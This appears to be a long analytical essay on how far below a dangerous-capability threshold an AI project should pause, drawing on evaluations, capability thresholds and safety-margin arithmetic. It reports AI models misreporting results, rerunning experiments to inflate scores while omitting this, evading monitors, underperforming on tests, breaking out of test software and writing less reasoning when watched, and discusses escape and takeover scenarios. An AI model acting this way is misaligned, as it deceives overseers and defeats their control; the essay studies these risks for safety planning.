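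A score of 82% can still leave a person with more than 18% of the work. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it. A reviewer had to check the experiment's setup to find the mistake, and on a large project that could take a good part of the time the AI had saved.

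On the November research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any project that wants AI reviewers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability doesn't reduce a model's preference for its own work and can increase it. A project could have one company's model review the work of another company's model, but models with similar training may overlook the same errors.

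Results with a clear score also need checking. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch test, which gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared their techniques with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the published technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch allowed for how much it slowed training.

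Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their records show they recognized that this would inflate the results. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion, so a project may not always be able to tell sabotage from poor work. They conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which makes the research less valuable.

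Studies in other fields suggest that models are better at carrying out research than at choosing it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a study in which 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories did rigorous research, but their work was less original than people's and still needed human guidance. The gap may close soon. Hall and Myers mention broader analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

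### What a computer can check

Reviewers have much less to do when a computer can check the work. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Programmers usually test such libraries by feeding them vast numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes, whereas a proof covers every input up to a set size. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), this kind of work used to take experts years. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it had to fix some of them before it could prove anything.

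A proof-checking program checks every step of a formal proof. If the checker is sound, it rejects a false step whether the author made it by accident or on purpose, so people don't have to trust the author or read the proof, which they often couldn't read. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude spent 11 days writing a 13-million-line computer-checked proof of the theorem. The original proof had 129 pages, and mathematicians needed months to verify it.

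People still have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the software proofs cover 239 entry points that programmers use for testing, with inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer. The proofs show that a program will finish without crashing or misusing memory, but it could still give the wrong answer.

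This difficulty is much worse in alignment research, because nobody has mathematically defined a system that pursues what its developers intend. Carlsmith notes that formal methods can't show whether a definition captures the idea behind it, so he counts checking this as conceptual research. The provably well-behaved designs that Kokotajlo hopes for under Plan A would need such a definition first. Until someone finds one, proofs are more likely to help with the ordinary software around a model, such as the programs that monitor it and control its access to the internet. Those proofs would make a hold safer, but they wouldn't show what the model is trying to do.

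### Is a system that could help already too dangerous?

Some skeptics, including Yudkowsky, expect that any AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous. One of his reasons, which Carlsmith quotes, is that the knowledge and reasoning this research requires would also help an AI manipulate people or escape. The AI would have to understand AI design, human psychology, game theory and computer security, and think in detail about how AI systems go wrong. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that worked only on biology, looking for ways to make adults more intelligent, would be less dangerous, but he expects that even this would probably end in disaster.

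Nate Soares of MIRI has a different reason, and he broadly endorsed Karnofsky's write-up of it. To do certain kinds of research well, a researcher has to keep asking what the work is for. People who do this sometimes discover that they care about something other than what they had assumed. An AI might do the same, and its developers would have no particular reason to expect to like what it discovered.

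Carlsmith replies that the work could be divided among many systems instead of coming from one brilliant system with grand aims of its own. Each could take on a limited task, such as tracing the cause of a behavior, repeating an experiment or proving a small theorem, and people could check the results one by one. Some of these results would improve the methods of checking, including AI-assisted review and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), and people could then give AI more of the conceptual work. Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, agreeing that people can see whether its results are good. Models already learn about the dangerous subjects from ordinary training text, so Carlsmith thinks that using models for alignment research is worth the added risk.

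The experiments by Wen, Chen and their colleagues support part of this reply, since their agents produced useful results that people could check, using models that nobody considers capable of a takeover. But the experiments provide little evidence about the hard part. Checking every piece also doesn't guarantee that the pieces fit together. Carlsmith gives the example of a huge team of ordinary people trying to judge new research in string theory. Dividing the paper among them would probably not be enough, even if AI systems debated it in front of them. A safety case for a new model has a similar problem, because somebody has to decide whether its many separate findings together support its conclusion.

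How much this matters depends on when a project needs research that nobody can test. Carlsmith assumes that people will need a lot of it before they can build a safe superintelligence. But he is cautiously optimistic that they can build trustworthy AI researchers, as good as the top human experts, without any major advance of that kind. He adds that building such researchers can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, since the latter would itself be a trustworthy researcher. If he is right, a project could use checkable research to build AI researchers it trusts, then give them the research that people can't check. If he is wrong, the project would need untrusted systems to supply the arguments for trusting them, and I think Yudkowsky's objection would then be very hard to answer.

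### What this means for the level of a hold

If human understanding limits the research, smarter systems add little. For example, if reviewers can thoroughly check only 200 results a year, a system that produces 10,000 a year gives the project no more checked results than one that produces 1,000.

A smarter system could still help by producing better results. In the example at the start of this section, 5% of the results were good. If a smarter system raised that to 20%, the same reviewers would accept 160 good results and 160 bad ones out of every 1,000, so half of what they accepted would be good, up from a sixth. But its mistakes might also be harder to spot. If reviewers accepted half of the bad results, they would accept 400 bad results along with the 160 good ones, and the good share would fall to 29%.

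Nobody knows how these rates will change as models approach expert level, but a race-free project has time to find out. Before each increase in capability, it could add known errors to the research that reviewers receive and count how many they catch. If they missed many, the project would have a strong reason to stop raising capability and spend the time training reviewers and improving their methods of checking research. Catching most of the errors wouldn't prove that the reviewers are reliable, because the test would include only the kinds of error that people already understand.

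The need for human review therefore weakens the case for spending the extra time as close to the danger threshold as possible. A higher capability level would be worth its added risk mainly if stronger systems made checking more reliable and people could confirm this on problems whose answers they already knew.

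## Which dangerous capability should set the stopping point?

A project has to choose which danger it means before it can stop "just below dangerous." GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reached the company's highest warning level for hacking but not for biology. On a test of debugging AI research, it fell short of the lower of the company's two levels. A project that most feared cyberattacks would have stopped before releasing Astra, while one that most feared self-improving AI could have kept going.

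Companies use such levels mainly to decide which safeguards a model needs. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

These are conditions for continuing, and a company can meet them quickly. On August 7, OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Partly for that reason, and partly because of the hack involving Hugging Face, it paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the August 7 decision.

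### Five candidates

| Capability | Harm | Typical test | Reached by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Progress outruns safety work and human oversight | Real research tasks, and how much staff depend on AI | Partly |
| Escaping or defeating safeguards | People can no longer monitor the system or shut it down | Tell the model to evade monitors or break out of a test environment | Partly |
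| Cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure or finance, and theft of AI models | Simulated networks, or real software in a laboratory | Yes, at OpenAI's Critical level |
| Help with biological weapons | A deliberately caused epidemic | Laboratory troubleshooting, and predicting experimental results | Not at OpenAI's Critical level |
| Large-scale manipulation | People make major decisions on the basis of false or slanted persuasion | Measure how far conversations change people's beliefs | No clear verdict |

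Automated AI research has the widest support as a limit. In 2024, scientists from several countries, including Turing Award winners, proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and help. The agreement in *AI 2040* targets the same danger by banning runaway intelligence explosions. But *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval.

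They propose two thresholds of their own. A company crosses the first when giving up its AI agents would set back its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. That happens roughly when AI more than doubles what the staff can do. Cotra estimates a four- to ninefold gain at Anthropic, so the company has probably crossed this threshold.

The second threshold is probably much higher. AI crosses it when a few people with ordinary technical skills could use AI agents to reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. No published evidence shows that any model has crossed this threshold, and Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross it. A project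 that chose "automated AI research" as its limit would already have stopped under the first definition, but might never stop under this one.

OpenAI measures something narrower. One of its tests uses 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the mark that would suggest High capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI runs four other tests of self-improvement, so this score alone doesn't show which level Astra has reached.

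A system that defeats its safeguards may not cause harm at once. Clymer and colleagues worry that such a system could copy itself onto the internet, acquire money and computing power, and become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving itself. The lab researcher who argued for conditional pauses in 2023 wanted a model's ability to copy itself and run unaided to be a trigger for pausing. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. It also broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software modeled on OpenAI's internal systems, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. The real versions of that software have further layers of protection behind them.

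OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules without being told to. Although the model had become more able to get around safeguards, it was apparently less inclined to do so. Under a limit based on ability, Astra would count as more dangerous than its predecessor, even though it behaves better.

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could help a novice make a known pathogen, and Critical if it could help an expert make a new one. Astra scored 48% on a test of finding mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures, above the 36% that would put a person at the 80th percentile of experts with PhDs. For the Critical level, OpenAI uses four tests in which the model predicts experimental results, and Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. It came closest on a test of whether modified viral shells would assemble properly, scoring 0.53 against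 a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set these thresholds partly by surveying outside experts and calls them preliminary.

Manipulation has the weakest tests. OpenAI's system card has capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement but none for manipulation, although Google DeepMind added one to its framework in 2025. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changes someone's mind, but the feared harm would come from millions of conversations, or from a few with people in power, and no laboratory can safely reproduce either. A race-free project should still take this danger seriously, because its staff will spend years working with persuasive systems and then decide whether to build stronger ones.

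### Models passed the hacking limit first

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy. Unlike the older network, Zero Energy has no weak path deliberately left for models to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

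GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's new network, Zero Energy, in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that its fastest took just over five hours. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last a lot longer.

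The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, there were no defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't describe the models as the public uses them. The results matter more to a developer, which has to contain a model before all its safeguards are in place.

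The verdict also depends on what counts as a hardened target. OpenAI calls a model Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. In OpenAI's laboratory, Astra took 41 hours to build a working attack on the official release of a widely used browser. Irregular, an outside security firm, had Astra attempt 226 other challenges. Astra solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

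Even so, one model was clearly much further along in hacking than in biology. The Critical rating did not mean that OpenAI had crossed the danger threshold, because that threshold depends on safeguards as well as skill. A race-free project could respond to hacking ability by keeping its models private and fixing the flaws they find. It still couldn't ignore the result, because a model that can break into a company's network has many of the skills it would need to escape the project's own network.

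### Why treaties limit computation instead

Proposed treaties often limit the computation used in training, as MIRI's draft does, because inspectors can check it. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but an inspector who knows how many chips a data center has, how fast they are and how long they run can calculate the largest model it could train. Rival governments are more likely to agree on that number than on what a biology test result means. Because more computation has generally produced more capable models, a cap also holds back all five dangers, along with any that nobody has thought of.

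The cap weakens as training methods improve. At the rate MIRI's draft assumes, a tenfold safety margin lasts about two years and a hundredfold margin about four. To keep capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year or stop people from improving the methods. AI that can do research would make this harder, because it could find better methods faster than governments renegotiate caps.

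A training cap also doesn't limit the computation a model uses when it runs. For the browser attack, OpenAI ran Astra at a very high reasoning setting with up to 64 helper agents. The size of the training run wouldn't include any of this computation.

A race-free project can test its own models directly, so it has less need for a proxy measure of their capabilities. A cap would still help by keeping outsiders from building a rival and limiting how far a single training run could overshoot the project's intended capability level.

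### Min-H and Max-C

The alignment roadmap published as a supplement to *AI 2040* instead starts from the work the project needs AI to do and considers how capable a system has to be to do it. The roadmap is a self-described very rough draft, written for a responsible company with rivals 1 to 12 months behind.

Min-H, short for minimum handoff, is the lowest level of general capability at which people could hand over the management of AI development to AI systems, if those systems were also sufficiently aligned. The systems would have to be able to automate at least AI research and the continuing technical work on safety. Developers could still make narrow improvements to particular skills after reaching this level. A system at Min-H may be badly misaligned, and under the proposal, developers would use the pause there to make it trustworthy.

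Max-C, short for maximum controllable, is the highest capability at which safeguards can still contain a system whatever its aims. A project has passed Max-C if its systems could get around the safeguards, or if the safeguards have become so burdensome that the systems do too little useful work. The burden, at least, does not yet seem too great, since OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

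Nobody knows whether Max-C or Min-H comes first on the capability curve. If Max-C does, safeguards can't contain any system able to do nearly all the research. The order depends partly on which skills AI learns late. A handoff might require good judgment about arguments that nobody can test. If AI learns this late, a system could be speeding up capability research enormously by the time it reached Min-H, and it would be much harder to contain.

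The roadmap recommends pausing at Min-H by default. It favors pausing late for the usual reasons, faster safety research and more relevant systems to study, but predicts that the need for human review would cancel most of the gain from pausing above Min-H. This default is right only if the climb to Min-H is fairly safe compared with what comes after, which the roadmap assumes without saying so.

They would depart from the default in several cases. The last column of the table shows how I think their advice would change for a project without rivals.

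| Case | Advice with rivals close behind | Without rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards would fail before Min-H | Probably continue, accepting some risk of losing control | Stop and improve the safeguards |
| The lead is unusually large | Pause earlier as well, and save enough time for Min-H | This becomes the normal case |
| Rivals advance mainly by stealing the leader's work | Slow down early, since this costs little | Nobody's pace to match, but theft could create a rival |
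| AI ability limits the research more than human understanding does, and safeguards still work | Continue past Min-H | Continue only after tests confirm both points |
| Reliable methods prevent hidden disloyalty above Min-H, but preparation for a handoff is unfinished | Probably continue past Min-H | Finish the preparation first |
| The plan is to enhance human minds or gain a military advantage, with no handoff | Continue if the plan needs stronger AI | Military advantage matters less, and enhancement can wait longer |
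| The company will keep training whatever its safety team advises | Safety staff may have to wait for stronger AI to finish preparing for a handoff | Should not arise |

### What changes without rivals

The first row matters most. With rivals a few months behind, the authors would accept some risk of losing control while increasing capability, because doing so leaves more time to prepare a handoff. They admit that the most likely outcome of their plan may still be a takeover by misaligned AI. A race-free project gains very little by risking a loss of control. It can stop below Max-C, spend a year or two improving safeguards, and continue to Min-H once those safeguards have raised Max-C above Min-H.

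A handoff is also less urgent for a project that has banned an intelligence explosion. The argument for handing over control at Min-H is that AI systems could manage an explosion much faster than people can, and people would otherwise lose track of it. Without an explosion, the project can leave people in charge for longer. It also doesn't have to save part of its lead to give the AI systems time to work safely after the handoff.

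So Min-H makes more sense as an upper limit for a race-free project than as a level to hurry toward. Systems at top-expert level could do virtually all the research, so they would probably satisfy Min-H, which puts Plan A's hold at or somewhat above that level. I think the project should hold at the lower of Min-H and Max-C, with a safety margin. That rule still requires a list of named dangers, because a project can't estimate Max-C without asking how its systems could escape, whom they could persuade to help them, and how much harm they could cause afterward.

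### One project, several stopping dates

Suppose a race-free project had begun in January 2026 with ten years to spend and had moved at the leading companies' speed until it reached its limit. The first three rows use published test results, and the last uses Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research.

| The project stops when AI can... | Date | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a small, weakly defended network unaided | April 2026 | About 9.7 years |
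| Possibly meet OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | August 2026 | About 9.4 years |
| Meet OpenAI's Critical level for biology | After September 2026 | Unknown |
| Do all AI research without people | About the end of 2028 | About 7 years |

The choice of which dangerous capability sets the stopping point affects the capability level far more than it affects the time left. Moving the limit from August 2026 to the end of 2028 would use up about a quarter of the remaining years. If METR's trend continued over those 28 months, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about 200-fold.

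Now suppose the project's break-out tests show that its safeguards would fail at the level it expects to reach in mid-2027. Max-C then falls at least eighteen months short of Min-H, because a system at Min-H must be able to automate AI research. A company six months ahead of its rivals couldn't wait for better safeguards without losing its lead, and the roadmap would probably recommend continuing. The race-free project would stop before mid-2027, with more than eight years left. It could spend three of them strengthening its safeguards and, if that worked, take another year and a half to reach Min-H, leaving about four years to spend at that level.

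## How precisely can the danger threshold be located?

A project that plans to stop before mid-2027 relies on three estimates: what its systems can do now, what level of ability would be dangerous, and how much the next training run will add. It could get any one of these wrong while getting the other two right. The less certain it is about them, the further below the danger threshold it has to stop.

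### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

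chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the model succeeds on half the tasks of length h, a third of those twice as long and two-thirds of those half as long. The horizon measures difficulty by how long people take, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

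In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth per year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave longer doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, found roughly the current rate and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate does not yet show this slowdown.

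Measurement is getting harder because METR keeps running out of tasks that models fail. A model that passes nearly every task might also be able to do much harder ones. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks beyond the newest models. Two months later, METR (2026) described about 230 tasks ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none above 30 hours. Estimates of models' time horizons were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Replacing the tasks is slow, since timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of work.

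This affects forecasters. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that in January her median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she concluded that her forecast was much too low. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to her original median, though the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed.

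Researchers know how fast AI capability is rising much more precisely than they know its current level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times, and doubling times changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

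These figures also cover the work that is easiest to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR staff rated the evaluations that models designed a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Such ratings are hard to turn into a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Abilities that tests miss

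A test shows what a model did with particular instructions and tools, and better instructions and tools can bring out abilities that nobody had noticed. METR therefore tries several agent programs on a small practice set and fixes avoidable failures before the main test, but the whole process typically takes only a week or two. Someone who spent a year with the same model might get more out of it, so a careful project would treat any test result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

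Models also increasingly suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes in one of AISI's pre-release tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

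A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on that thought. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic has tried to measure whether it does by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or even in which direction.

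The worst case for a project locating the danger threshold is a model that recognizes a test of dangerous abilities and deliberately does badly. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning that helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and that also caught many cases of cheating. This method depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning, and OpenAI has since found that its agents write noticeably less of it when told that a monitor is watching, 凤凰网 reports. A developer can also train a model briefly on correct answers and see whether its score jumps sharply. In 2025, AISI ran an exercise to compare ten detection methods.

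### What level would be dangerous?

Even a perfect measurement of ability wouldn't be enough to locate the danger threshold. No system has caused the kind of catastrophe in question, so there are no known examples above the threshold. The project has to reason from partial evidence about which tasks an attack would require, how well its safeguards would hold and how skills shown in a test would carry over to the real world.

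The last of these is a very large source of error. The gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work inside AI companies amounts to more than five doublings, and he says it has been widening. If succeeding at a real takeover attempt is more like messy work inside a company than like a benchmark, the threshold is much further up the capability curve than benchmarks suggest. But a hacking task with a clear goal may be closer to the benchmark, and nobody knows which comparison is right.

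Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that no scale of AI capability has a unit that stays the same size along the whole scale, as a degree Celsius does. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. A safety margin is a distance, so a project can't measure one without such a unit.

Doublings of the time horizon are a usable but imperfect substitute in the present range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, for AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling. The result supports counting in doublings at the lengths that matter now, but not beyond the longest tasks studied, and a danger threshold at several hundred hours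 would be well beyond those.

People with excellent access still disagree about whether a company has crossed its own thresholds. METR says that much of the private evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers, like METR, were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who works at METR, read the resulting assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous edition.

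### How far will the next model jump?

Claude Opus 4.6 arrived two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's central estimate of the time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, or 1.3 doublings, where the present trend would predict 0.7. Given the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6, the true gain could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 3.7 doublings. The developer would have had to decide whether to train Opus 4.6 before having these estimates.

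Jumps in capability can look larger from outside than they are. Someone who sees only public models can argue that Claude Mythos was a sudden step, but according to Mowshowitz, progress looks like steady acceleration when Anthropic's internal models are included. In early 2025, Greenblatt thought a big increase in reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress, but by August he had seen no very large jumps. This record is fairly reassuring, although Anthropic still lists a sudden change with scale as a limitation of its risk assessment.

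A smooth rise in skill can produce a sudden change in what a system achieves. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 4% of attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds in 55%. A similar effect may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, while its successor broke in on every completed run.

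### Acting on what nobody can rule out

AI companies have already been unable to tell whether some models had crossed a danger threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include stronger security against theft and stricter limits on help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI followed the same rule in August 2026 when it decided that Astra might be Critical for hacking, and it paused some training as a result.

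The rule makes sense, since wrongly assuming a model is safe does more harm than wrongly assuming it is dangerous. The companies in the two 2025 cases also gave up little by following it, because they added safeguards and still released the models. But a race-free project that applied the rule to the danger threshold would have to stop raising capability, perhaps for years.

The project would also have to decide how confident it needs to be that a system is safe. Nobody can rule out danger completely, and the worse the tests become, the sooner a strict version of the rule requires stopping. This gives the project a strong incentive to pay for better tests, provided the people who want to continue don't also judge the results.

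### Drift during a hold

Capability can rise during a hold even if nobody trains anything, because people can learn to give the same model better instructions, more useful software and a better way of dividing up work. The trade body techUK, summarizing AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says such scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing the frontier. During a hold, the AI systems would probably write much of this scaffolding themselves.

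More computing power has a similar effect, because a model can reason for longer or try many approaches and keep the best. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates very loosely that companies run their models with 10,000 times the computing power available to ordinary users. A danger level estimated from public use could therefore be a misleading guide to what the same model can do inside the project.

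The time horizon would not capture part of this drift. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, which is a sensible way to measure one agent. But 1,000 copies that each search one piece of software for flaws could find far more flaws in a week than a single copy. If Plan A's computing power grew 32-fold during the hold, each copy's horizon might barely change while the combined danger from all the copies increased.

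A project would have to retest its frozen models regularly, each time with the best tools and the most computing power that anyone on its staff could use. It could also freeze the tools, though that would hinder research somewhat. If drift added half a doubling a year, a modest rate made up for illustration, a five-year hold would end 2.5 doublings above where it began. Improved safeguards might raise the threshold as fast, but the project couldn't count on that at the start.

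### What a safety margin costs

A project's estimate of its systems' level could plausibly have a standard error (the typical size of the error) of two doublings. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 2.5 doublings above the central estimate, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.25 doublings on that side. Errors in the human task times contribute a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If these two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 1.7. Including an error of one doubling for abilities that tests miss, combined the same way, brings the total to two.

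The project accepts a 5% chance that it is over the line when it stops. If errors follow a bell curve, the true level lies more than 1.645 standard errors above the estimate 5% of the time, so:

safety margin = 1.645 × 2 = 3.3 doublings

At 3.6 months per doubling, the project has to stop almost twelve months before it expects to reach the danger threshold. At that point, its systems will handle tasks about a tenth as long as those at the threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 hours, about six months of one person's work, the project would stop at roughly 100 hours, or two and a half weeks.

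The loss in research is smaller than tenfold, because many tasks are short and people still have to check the results. The last column of the table is based on the purely illustrative assumption that each doubling makes alignment research 20% faster.

| Standard error, in doublings | Accepted chance of being over the line | Safety margin, in doublings | Months at the present pace | Task length compared with the threshold | Research speed compared with the threshold |
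|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.6 | 6 | 1/3 | 74% |
| 2 | 5% | 3.3 | 12 | 1/10 | 55% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.7 | 17 | 1/25 | 43% |
| 3 | 5% | 4.9 | 18 | 1/31 | 41% |

In the second row, five years of holding would produce as much research as 2.7 years at the threshold. If each doubling made research 40% faster, research would run at a third of its threshold speed, and the five years would be worth about 1.7. The amount of research lost by holding below the threshold therefore depends heavily on how much each doubling helps.

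The margin is probably too small, because it was calculated as if the threshold were known. If the estimate of the threshold also has a standard error of two doublings, the combined error is 2.8 doublings and the margin grows to 4.7. The 2.5 doublings of drift in the earlier example would be added to that. Converting the margin into months also becomes unreliable higher up the curve, where AI does more of the research. In *AI 2040*'s default case, two months separate top-expert AI from superintelligence, so a project should set its margin in capability, not time.

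### Does the uncertainty favor an early stop?

Some advocates of stopping early conclude from numbers like these that a project needing a margin of 3.3 doublings should already have stopped if the best estimate puts the danger threshold three doublings above today's best public models, at about 216 hours. A larger error in the estimate could put the stopping point below the level at which AI is much use for alignment research. MIRI's team sets its limit far below any expected danger for essentially this reason.

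Supporters of slow growth reply that the margin depends on how a project climbs. Before each training run, the project must leave room for the expected jump and for the error in predicting it. If runs add 1.3 doublings on average, with a standard error of one, the project needs to be five doublings below the threshold before it starts a run:

1.3 + 1.645 × √(2² + 1²) = 5.0

If the project trains in steps of 0.3 doublings and can predict each to within 0.2, it needs a margin of only 3.6 doublings. Small steps let it go about 1.4 doublings further at the same risk, which is five months of progress at the present pace. They also require more training runs, each followed by a week or two of testing. A race-free project has time for this, but a company in a race usually doesn't.

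Smaller capability increases also give a project more warning. In the 30-step attack example, a single jump in per-step reliability takes the success rate from 4% to 55%. A project that raised reliability two percentage points at a time would see 4%, 8%, 16%, 29% and then 55%, and could stop partway. The anonymous lab researcher who defended conditional pauses in 2023 wanted developers to judge a model's safety after training it, and thought a cautious enough trigger could make the risk of pausing too late tiny.

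This reply is right about jumps, but it helps much less with the other two uncertainties. Testing four closely spaced models instead of one halves the random part of the measurement error, but it does not reduce any error that all four tests share, such as wrong human times or a habit of holding back. With the figures above, the standard error falls only from 2.0 to 1.7 and the margin from 3.3 doublings to 2.8. A model that recognizes every test and underperforms a little more each time would produce a smooth, reassuring curve.

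A slow climb could still help indirectly if the project used the time to reduce those shared errors. It could pay for reliable measurements of how long people take on tasks lasting hundreds of hours. It could also train some models to hide an ability, then have testers practice finding it without knowing which models have it. If this work cut the standard error from two doublings to one, the margin would shrink by 1.6 doublings, which is more than the project gains by taking small steps.

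## How much risk builds up over years spent just below the threshold?

A safety margin reduces the chance that a project stops at too high a capability level, but it doesn't make the following years safe. The longer the project holds, the more likely it is that a monitoring program will stop working, or that a thief will copy a model and run it without monitoring. Either event would lower the danger threshold, perhaps below the level of systems the project already has.

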